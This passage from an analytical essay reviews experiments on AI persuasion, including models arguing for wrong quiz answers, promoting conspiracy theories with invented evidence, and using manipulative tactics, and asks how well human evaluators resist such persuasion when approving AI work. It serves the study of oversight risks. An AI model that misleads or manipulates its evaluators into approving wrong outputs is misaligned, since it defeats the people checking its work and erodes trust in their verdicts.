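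The other characteristic, and the one that matters most for evaluators, was how much the listener already knew about the issue. AI's lead was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more. Prior knowledge therefore reduced the lead by less than a quarter, which seems to support the premise that evaluators resist persuasion about equally well whatever their expertise.

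But the AI's lead is the difference between two persuaders' effects, so it can stay the same even when listeners' resistance varies a great deal. Suppose uninformed listeners move 14 points for the AI and 8 for a debater, while informed listeners move 8 points for the AI and 2 for the debater. The AI leads by 6 points in both groups, although the informed listeners resist it far better. Similarly, a consistent lead across the 45 subgroups shows that AI is the better persuader for almost every kind of listener, but not whether all of them are equally easy to persuade.

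The range of knowledge was also narrow, since even people who knew more than most of the public about the pension age knew far less about it than a tax lawyer knows about tax law. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is closer to an evaluator's task because it looked at persuasion toward wrong answers. Self-reported expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict who would resist, but need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, did. People who call themselves experts are not always experts, so this may not hold for real specialists. If it does, resistance may depend more on an evaluator's habits of mind than on their field, and so vary less between fields than knowledge does.

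### Differences from an evaluator's job

Critics of this research mostly argue that its experiments make persuasion too easy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls it "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. He contrasts it with one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections, where only 1.7% of voters texted by an AI chatbot replied.

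This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon swing elections, but a weaker reason to think evaluators are safe, because they resemble the paid participants in both respects.

Other features of the setting have effects that are harder to predict. The persuaders were strangers to their listeners, whereas an evaluator may have worked with the same AI system for months and come to rely on it. The platform also prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have widened AI's lead. This would affect the comparison between AI and human persuaders much more than the estimate of how far AI moves people.

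Listeners also had no warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not change its effect. Evaluators nearly always know that a machine produced the work they are judging. They are less likely to know that the machine is arguing for a conclusion regardless of whether it is right, which seems more useful to know.

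### Effects faded within months

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the listeners to a follow-up survey, typically 10 months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about 5 months after it for the other two. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effects of human persuaders had also faded. Listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus to divide, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave. Unlike the main experiments, the survey was not preregistered.

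Much of the fading may happen early. David Rand, a senior author of earlier studies of AI and voters, told AFP that about half the effect remained after one month in Britain and a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

Evaluators often decide on the spot, so the fading of an AI's persuasive effect could help only where someone re-examines accepted work months later, without the AI's case in front of them. An organisation that audited a sample of old approvals this way might find errors that had seemed convincing at the time. Fading would offer less protection to an evaluator who talks to the same system every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

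### A 14-point shift and the rate of wrong approvals

AI's effect of about 14 pp is an average movement along a scale. It doesn't mean that 14% of listeners changed sides, or that an evaluator facing the same AI would approve 14% of its wrong outputs. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a shift of about 10 points to a customer who arrives at a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring wine, so the customer's order doesn't change.

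An average shift of 14 points could mean that every listener moved 14 points, or that one in seven moved from 0 to 100 and the rest did not move. The number of decisions that change depends on how many people switch from no to yes. Among listeners who began opposed to the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. The AI's share is far more than 14%, though some opponents close to the middle would have switched after any conversation.

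In other studies, the shift in points and the percentage of voters who switch happen to be close. According to Vanguard, chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, and about one in 10 said they would switch their vote. In the United States the shift was almost four points, and about one in 25 switched. This match depends on how many voters were already close to switching, so it may not hold elsewhere.

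The following invented example applies the same reasoning to evaluators. Suppose many evaluators look at the same wrong output, and each approves it if their confidence that it is right exceeds 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the AI's argument raises everyone's confidence by 14 points.

| Average belief before the argument | Wrong approvals before | Wrong approvals after |
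|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 46% |
| 45 | 31% | 82% |

The persuasive effect is the same in every row, but the rise in wrong approvals ranges from about 5 to 51 percentage points. An effect of this size does little damage when evaluators already have good reason to reject the output, and leads them to a wrong verdict most of the time when they are nearly undecided.

The example also assumes that an argument for a wrong output persuades evaluators as much as an argument about policy persuades the public. We can't confirm this from the contests, because none of the stances argued in them was wrong, so there were no false positives to count. Measuring false positives requires questions with known answers.

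## A paid quiz in which AI argued for right and wrong answers

A quiz can show how often a persuader gets people to accept a wrong answer. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) described such a test in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The team later revised it under a new lead author and retitled it *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026).

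In the main experiment, held in February 2025, 888 people in the United States took an online quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. 180 worked alone, 354 exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 354 with another participant. For each question, the AI or human persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers paid £10 bonuses, twice the standard fee, to the most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders.

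For trivia questions, participants judged whether a statement was true, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Illusion questions offered the right answer and an invented one. For example, one question was whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. Forecasting questions were about events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the quiz, so neither side could know the answer.

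A quiz taker's job resembles an evaluator's more than a survey respondent's does. Quiz takers had to choose between two answers, and a wrong choice reduced their chance of a bonus. The same partner argued honestly on some questions and dishonestly on others, without revealing which. The researchers had warned quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The main difference from most evaluators is that quiz takers had to rely on their own knowledge, because the rules banned web searches and allowed at most three minutes per question.

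### Effects on accuracy

A follow-up experiment with 559 people tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. This experiment replaced the forecasting questions with ones about personal finance and conspiracy theories, so its results need a different baseline from the first experiment's.

| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
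|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Quiz takers chose wrong answers 30% of the time when working alone, about 38% when human persuaders argued for those answers, and about 45% when Claude did.

Claude raised participants' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a wrong one. If those effects stayed the same no matter how often Claude argued for the right answer, listening to it would improve accuracy overall only if it did so more than about 55% of the time. For DeepSeek, the threshold would be about 68%.

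### Whether truth helps the persuader

As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, people who already answer 70% of questions correctly have more room to fall than to rise. Those figures may therefore exaggerate AI's ability to mislead people relative to its ability to inform them. Converting the percentages to odds removes much of this distortion.

The forecasting questions are best left out, since even the persuader didn't know their answers. On the trivia and illusion questions, quiz takers working alone were right about 80% of the time, judging by the gains and losses that Liu and colleagues report. They were right 94% of the time when Claude argued for the right answer and 60% when it argued for the wrong one. The force of its arguments, measured by how much they multiplied the odds, was then roughly

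$$\text{for right answers: } \frac{94/6}{80/20} \approx 3.9, \qquad \text{for wrong answers: } \frac{80/20}{60/40} \approx 2.7.$$

The same calculation for human persuaders gives about 2.2 to 1 for right answers and 1.6 to 1 for wrong ones. Arguing for the right answer therefore helped humans and Claude by about the same proportion. This would make sense if the advantage came from what quiz takers already knew, which doesn't depend on who is arguing. Claude's force of 2.7 to 1 for wrong answers is well above the 1.6 to 1 estimated for GPT-4o from the political experiments. All these figures are rough because they average over easy and hard questions.

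Quiz takers' resistance to persuasion varied by subject and was lower on the forecasting questions, where they knew less. The reported averages imply that Claude got them to predict against the recent trend about 57% of the time, and to choose wrong answers to the trivia and illusion questions 40% of the time.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs that are hard for most people to check during a conversation. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in all but one experiment.

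| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it moved people toward conspiracy theories about as far as it moved them away. The newer models also showed no consistent advantage for truth, because some were better at moving people toward the theories and others at moving them away. However, arguing against a theory produced large changes of mind more often than arguing for one. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while only 7% moved that far toward one.

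Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model looked for accurate evidence and ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, its effect was still about 64% of standard GPT-4o's.

A persuader can mislead people without making false claims. Belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. An evaluator who checks each claim separately could miss it.

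*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests more directly whether truth helps when the listener cannot check. Undergraduates answered questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, then argued for a right or a wrong answer in five conversations with each student. The first conversation was about a question the student felt very confident about. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with the student in that conversation, it won 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. On questions where students had little confidence, truth gave no detectable advantage. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 won 76% of those conversations when arguing for right answers and 82% when arguing for wrong ones.

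Truth seems to help a persuader mainly because of what the listener already knows, and on average it doesn't help when the listener lacks that knowledge. An evaluator who can't check an output therefore can't count on a false argument sounding weaker than a true one.

People may still be more careful about what they endorse in public than about what they believe. In the final conspiracy experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Debunking reduced the share who would post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised that share by only about 9 points when they promoted the theory, and neither increase was statistically significant. Evaluators can also be held responsible for what they approve, so they might approve fewer wrong outputs than their private beliefs would suggest. This protection would be weaker if nobody traced bad approvals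 back to the evaluator.

### How persuasion waned with repeated exposure

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but human persuaders did not. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. That lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth question. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead of human persuaders and had lost almost all of that lead by the end.

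Most of the decline came from wrong answers. Claude's success rate when arguing for them fell by 1.58 percentage points per question, from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. Its success rate when arguing for right answers fell much less, and that drop could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues found a likely reason: quiz takers grew warier of Claude after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Knowledgeable quiz takers are more likely to catch an error and to resist later arguments, which could produce a drop even if nobody had grown warier. But the same drop should then have appeared with human persuaders, and their success hardly changed after similar episodes (60.0% to 59.1%).

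Quiz takers may also have tired of Claude's style. A newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive phrases and rhetorical habits per conversation from Claude, and 3.1 from human persuaders. About nine in ten quiz takers recognised that Claude was an AI, but that belief alone probably doesn't explain the decline. About half of those with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI, and they showed no significant decline.

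In the experiments with GPT-4.5, students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely less on an assistant that was always wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. After four conversations, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded students on the next question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. A later experiment with 420 students, which randomly assigned who received feedback, found the same pattern.

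The results most likely differed because the quiz was easier. The people who took it could catch some of Claude's errors without help, whereas the students got only about half of their questions right. If so, exposure would mainly protect evaluators in fields where they already catch some errors.

Feedback did not fully protect people. Students who had just seen the assistant give four wrong answers still accepted its advice 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about. Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time in the quiz, which gave people many chances to notice. A system that is wrong once in a hundred outputs would give an evaluator far fewer chances.

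### Expressed conviction as an explanation

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude was more persuasive partly because it expressed more conviction. If they are right, persuasion is more likely to be a general skill, because sounding certain requires no knowledge of the subject.

To measure conviction, the researchers counted words from published lists. Maximizers, such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally", express the extreme end of a scale. Boosters, such as "very" and "really", express a high degree, and hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", express doubt. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether Claude used each type of word more than people did and whether using it was associated with greater success. Only maximizers met both conditions. Claude used fewer hedges than people, but hedging did not predict whether a persuader succeeded. Claude also wrote about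 five times as many words per question, but word count no longer reliably predicted success once the analysis included the other measures.

Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than human persuaders did, and the analysis attributes about 1.5 points of Claude's nearly 8-point lead to that difference. Claude wrote about 700 words over a whole quiz, so the difference comes to roughly one extra maximizer per quiz taker. One word probably didn't do much by itself. More likely, it went along with other features of Claude's writing that the researchers didn't measure. Their word list also left out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the sample conversations.

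One of the GPT-4.5 experiments gives another reason for doubt. Some students saw only an unhedged statement that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons, while others had a conversation. On questions where students were confident and right, 17% accepted a wrong answer after seeing the statement, compared with 42% after the conversation. Certainty without an argument was therefore much less effective, though the two groups also received different descriptions of the adviser. Conviction may still make an argument more effective, but Hackenburg and colleagues later traced AI's lead over expert persuaders mainly to the amount of information it delivered.

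### Differences between models

Claude beat human persuaders at arguing for both right and wrong answers, but DeepSeek beat them only at arguing for wrong ones. On the trivia and illusion questions, quiz takers followed DeepSeek to the wrong answer 34.7% of the time and human persuaders 28.2% of the time. When arguing for right answers, DeepSeek and the humans both succeeded about nine times in ten, which left little room for a difference. Claude's lead in arguing for right answers was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the 12 easiest questions. Its lead in arguing for wrong answers remained, and it got quiz takers to choose the wrong answer on half of the remaining questions.

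DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude but persuaded people less often overall, another sign that words of certainty are only a small part of the explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested DeepSeek in a separate experiment and compared it with human persuaders from the first.

Models also differ in whether they will mislead people. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. The other three models in the 2026 test mostly complied. A developer can therefore train a model to refuse such requests, but this would protect evaluators only if the model also avoided misleading them when nobody had asked it to and its training had rewarded it for winning approval.

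The revised quiz paper covers only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, which are old models by late 2026, so its error rates probably understate how often a current model could get people to accept a wrong answer. The conspiracy study's last experiment is the closest thing to an update. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by almost twice as much as standard GPT-4o had, although the newer models also wrote about twice as many words per conversation.

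## One model's persuasion in public policy, finance and health

Giving one model the same kind of job in several fields is a more direct test of whether persuasive skill carries over between subjects. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. They ran a separate experiment for each field (public policy, finance and health) in each country (the UK, the US and India), nine in all, and recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working websites.

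### The three tasks

In every task, participants marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then marked their position again. The public policy task used real proposals, such as withdrawing tax breaks from private schools in the UK or replacing farm subsidies with cash payments in India. In the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a riskier one, aiming for the most profit over five years. In the health task, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one more effective and the other less risky.

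The researchers invented the funds and supplements, so participants could not already have opinions about them. As in the contests with debaters, no choice counted as wrong.

About a third of the participants read information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. The cards also argued for only one side. For example, if the researchers wanted to steer someone toward the risky fund, the cards gave three points in its favour and three against the stable one. The experiments therefore compare a chatbot with a few short written arguments, and do not include a group that saw no persuasion.

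Gemini always had a hidden goal of moving the participant toward one option. In half of its conversations, the instructions also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

Akbulut and colleagues used two criteria to count someone as persuaded, depending on where the person started. People who initially disagreed with the persuader had to cross the midpoint of the scale. People who began neutral or on the persuader's side had to move at least half of the remaining distance, so someone at 60 had to reach 80.

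Each task then offered two actions, one free and one that cost money. In public policy, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a financial adviser and invest a bonus in their chosen strategy. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups and investments were fictitious.

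### Results by field

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, for example, 327 of the 502 people who started on the other side switched after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, or odds of 1.87 to 1. Of the 435 comparable people who read cards, 153 switched, or odds of 0.54 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 means Gemini did no better than the cards.

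| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides | Goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79† |
| Strengthened belief | Manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04† |
| Strengthened belief | Goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Took the free action | Manipulate | 1.34 | 1.20† | 1.07† |
| Took the free action | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.16† | 1.05† |
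| Took the paid action | Manipulate | 1.25† | 1.52 | 1.16† |
| Took the paid action | Goal only | 1.25† | 1.38 | 1.02† |

† Not statistically distinguishable from the cards.

On both measures of belief, Gemini's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, smaller in public policy and smallest in health. When given only the goal, Gemini strengthened people's beliefs about supplements less often than the cards did.

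Effects on actions were smaller, and the fields ranked differently. Gemini reliably increased the free action only in public policy, where petition signing rose from 34% to about 40%. The paid action reliably increased only in finance, with 60% to 62% of people investing some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Investing the bonus shows confidence in one's own final strategy, which was not always the one Gemini had argued for.

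King (2026), summarising the results for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, wrote that success in one domain does not predict success in another. If that is right, it counts against the premise that persuasive skill carries over between subjects. But the conclusion rests on only three fields, and the cards differed between them.

### Whether the health cards were better

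Every odds ratio depends on how well the cards worked, and they worked unusually well in health. The participant counts in the paper show what share of each group changed position.

| Outcome | Source of the arguments | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Switched sides | Gemini, goal only | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| Switched sides | Gemini, manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |
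| Strengthened belief | Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Strengthened belief | Gemini, goal only | 55% | 42% | 50% |
| Strengthened belief | Gemini, manipulate | 56% | 49% | 59% |

When instructed to manipulate, Gemini strengthened beliefs most often in health and least often in finance. The odds ratios for strengthened belief give the reverse order, with finance highest because the finance cards hardly worked. Perhaps few people will put nearly all their money into one fund after reading six short statements.

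Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because of how they presented their arguments. The policy cards summarised opinions from web searches and the finance cards gave analysts' views, but the health cards were reviews by supposed users. One reviewer reported being "out cold in 15 minutes" after taking a sleep tablet. Participants may have found such testimony more convincing than an analyst's summary.

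By a rough calculation, if the health cards had worked only as well as the policy cards, the model instructed to manipulate would have had odds ratios in health of about 2.7 for switching sides and 1.6 for strengthening beliefs. Both are slightly higher than its results in public policy. When given only the goal, the model would have had ratios of about 1.5 and 1.1, still lower than in public policy.

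So the cards can explain the weak health result when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, but probably not all of it when Gemini had only the goal. In that condition, the model's own behaviour seems to have contributed. Participants rated its knowledge at an average of 2.8 out of 5 in health, on a scale starting at 1, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy. They also found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues think Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it keep closely to the information in its instructions.

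Other evidence suggests that any such safeguard was narrow. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that, without any special tricks, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, even on topics such as radicalisation. But a model can agree to argue for something and still argue cautiously. If caution explains the health result, that result reflects Google's training choices more than the limits of the model's skill, and another developer's model might not be as cautious.

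### Separating skill from resistance

A difference between fields could come from the model, if it argues better about some subjects, or from people, if they are harder to move on some subjects. The illustration in the first section wrote the odds of accepting a claim as *P*/*R*, persuasive force divided by resistance. If we apply the same simple formula to a whole field, the odds ratio becomes

$$\frac{P_{\text{Gemini}}/R}{P_{\text{cards}}/R} = \frac{P_{\text{Gemini}}}{P_{\text{cards}}}.$$

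If people resist a chatbot and a card equally, their resistance cancels out of the odds ratios, which then measure how persuasive Gemini was compared with the cards in each field. A low ratio in health doesn't show that people resist persuasion about health, since the cards persuaded them easily.

The raw percentages have the opposite problem of mixing Gemini's skill with people's resistance. Cards persuaded about the same share of people to switch sides in finance (35%) as in public policy (31%), but Gemini persuaded many more in finance. The data fit two explanations. If the cards were equally forceful in both fields, people were about equally resistant, and Gemini argued better about funds than about policies. If the finance cards were weaker, people must have been less resistant in finance, and Gemini's skill may have varied less than it seems.

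Comparing the two sets of instructions within each field does isolate the model's effect, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. The people and the subject were alike, and only Gemini's behaviour differed. In health, instructions to manipulate raised the share who switched sides from 41% to 55%. In public policy, the share rose from 46% to 49%, which could be chance. The larger rise in health is a modest sign that a model's persuasive performance varies by subject, whatever its underlying ability.

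To separate the two sources fully, researchers would need persuaders whose relative strength they already knew, or several persuaders tested in every field. If the same persuaders were the most effective in every field, that would suggest a general skill, and any difference between fields in how far people moved on average would reflect the people more than the persuaders. Neither comparison is possible with one model and three different sets of cards.

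The participants in all three fields were also members of the public, so even a perfect measure of their resistance to persuasion would not show how well a fund manager or a pharmacist would resist it.

### Differences between countries

Comparing countries shows how resistance to the same model varies between groups of people. Akbulut and colleagues compared each pair of countries on both measures of belief and both actions in all three fields. India differed reliably from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US were more alike, with no reliable difference in 7 of 12 comparisons according to the paper's table (its text gives 9 of 14).

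Indian participants were more likely than the others to take both actions in public policy and health, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs in those fields. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs about policy and to donate.

These comparisons combine all participants in each country, including those who read cards. They show that the groups behaved differently, but not that Gemini's advantage over the cards differed between countries. Indian participants might have been more willing to sign a petition or order a supplement whatever the source of the arguments.

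The materials also differed between countries. Each country had its own policies, India had its own funds, and the public policy bonuses were £3, $3 and ₹180, so a donation did not cost the same everywhere. The health task is the fairest comparison because the paper lists a single set of supplements for all three countries. In that task, beliefs in India still differed from those in the UK and the US, with no reliable difference between the latter two. This is some evidence against the premise that evaluators are similarly resistant to persuasion, since even members of the public given the same choice responded differently depending on where they lived.

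### Manipulative cues and success

Akbulut and colleagues also used another language model to count how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, in the public policy conversations only. The count covered eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning another group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not.

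More than three times as many responses contained manipulation in the first condition, but Gemini changed about as many minds in both. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. The researchers did not assign these cues at random, so Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt mostly when someone was already resisting.

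The counts are also uncertain. The counting model's labels matched those of experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but its accuracy against human labels fell to 57% on borderline cases. Neither the experts nor the ordinary readers who labelled the borderline cases agreed closely with the model's labels.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes similar results from a smaller British test with 610 participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. With so few participants, the test could have missed a moderate improvement. Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for harmful manipulation.

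These results fit the levers study, in which information persuaded people better than psychological techniques did. But Gemini may not have relied on rational persuasion even when it used few cues, because it still concealed its goal and presented only one side, and none of the eight cues covers the selective use of true facts. An evaluator who watched for fear and flattery could therefore miss most of what was persuading them.

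### Changing opinions and prompting action

Gemini affected beliefs and actions differently, which raises the question of whether a system that can persuade people on any subject might still be much better at some kinds of persuasion than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with real petitions in two experiments, which collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults.

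Participants talked for about seven minutes to a model instructed to get them to sign a petition on a subject such as electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. Signing required them to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A control group talked to a model about something non-political, such as recycling. The first experiment used five models and three kinds of persuasive instruction, and the second used four models and eight persuasion strategies.

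The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Support for the petition also rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. In the first, the share of a bonus that people gave to the organisation behind the petition rose by 4.9 percentage points. This increase was smaller than AI's lead over canvassers in the fundraising contest held by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the conversations in that contest were entirely about giving.

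Surprisingly, the conversations that did most to change opinions were not the ones that did most to get signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is weaker evidence of two separate skills than it may appear. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. Each combination in the first experiment also had only about 430 participants, so its signing rate is uncertain by roughly four points either way. Noise that large would hide a moderate correlation, so the finding is best read as a lack of evidence that the two skills go together.

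The evidence about information is stronger because two different tests, one in each experiment, gave similar results. In the first experiment, telling a model to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount. In the second, supplying facts was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. The most effective instructions for getting signatures let the model choose among all the strategies and raised signing by 23.7 points, while getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2.

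In the other test, people reported how much they had learned. In both experiments, their answers correlated closely with the effect on opinion (0.87 and 0.85) and were unrelated to the effect on signing.

The split between opinion and action may arise partly because different people responded. In further analysis, opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition at first, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. Changing a sceptic's mind takes new reasons, but a supporter may only need prompting to sign. The split therefore does not prove that a model needs two different skills.

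All eight strategies also worked fairly well at getting signatures, with only 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst. The model did not need a particular technique to get people to act, which suggests a fairly broad ability. But ranking models by how far they change opinions might not identify those best at getting people to act.

An evaluator's approval expresses a belief that the work is correct, but it is also an action, often a single click. An evaluator who doubts an output resembles the participants who did not support the petition, and a system would probably need convincing reasons to change their mind. An evaluator who already leans toward approval, perhaps because the system has a good record, is more like the existing supporters and might pass a wrong output after a little encouragement to finish the review. Limiting how many claims a system can make would do less to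 protect this second evaluator.

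## Nine persuasion tests run on the same fifteen models

If persuasion were a single skill, we would expect the same models to persuade best at every task. The experiments with Gemini 3 Pro couldn't show whether they do, because they tested only one model. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of AI persuasion on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings.

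All nine tests are automated, and another language model plays the listener or judge when a test needs one. This let the researchers collect about 2,500 persuasion attempts from each model and include tasks, such as fraud, that would be unethical to try on people.

### Comparing two rankings

The tests score models in different units, such as dollars donated or points on a belief scale, so the researchers compared only the order in which each test placed the models. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If *n* models have no tied ranks, and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, then

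$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose one test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks the same models 2, 1, 4, 3. Every model's rank differs by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6.$$

These two tests agree on which models make up the top half, but disagree about the order within each half.

### The tests and the models

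| Test | The model's task | What sets the score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about society or politics | Change in the listener's stated support | Rational |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments | A judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 | Rational |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | A scoring model trained on human judgements | Rational |
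| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in the listener's stated intentions | Rational |
| Benign Request | Talk a resisting listener into something harmless | A judge's rating of the attempt | Rational |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the listener gives that answer | Manipulative |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and ask for money | Dollars given, out of 100 | Manipulative |
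| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret word unawares | Share of games won | Manipulative |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a group of three | How far the other two move to that answer | Manipulative |

In three of the original tests, each model also played the listener it was trying to persuade, so a model that was easy to persuade could look persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave all fifteen models the same listener, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same judge, GPT-4o, so differences in scores within a test came from the persuaders.

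The models range from Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, both from 2026. The other frontier models in the comparison are Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5.

### How well the rankings agree

A low correlation can mean that two tests measure different things, or only that their scores are noisy. To measure the noise, the researchers repeatedly split each test's items into random halves and checked how closely the models' scores on the two halves matched. Eight tests passed the usual standard of 0.80. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, so the researchers left it out of most of the analysis.

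Among the eight reliable tests, the rankings from any two correlated at 0.25 on average and 0.73 at most. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average only to 0.29, while researchers commonly expect about 0.7 from two measures of the same thing. Having only fifteen models adds more uncertainty than noise in the tests does, and leaves a plausible range of 0.00 to 0.50 for the average.

Seven different models came first on the nine tests. Picking nine winners at random from the fifteen models would also give about seven different ones on average, so the first-place results give no evidence that the same model tends to be best across tests.

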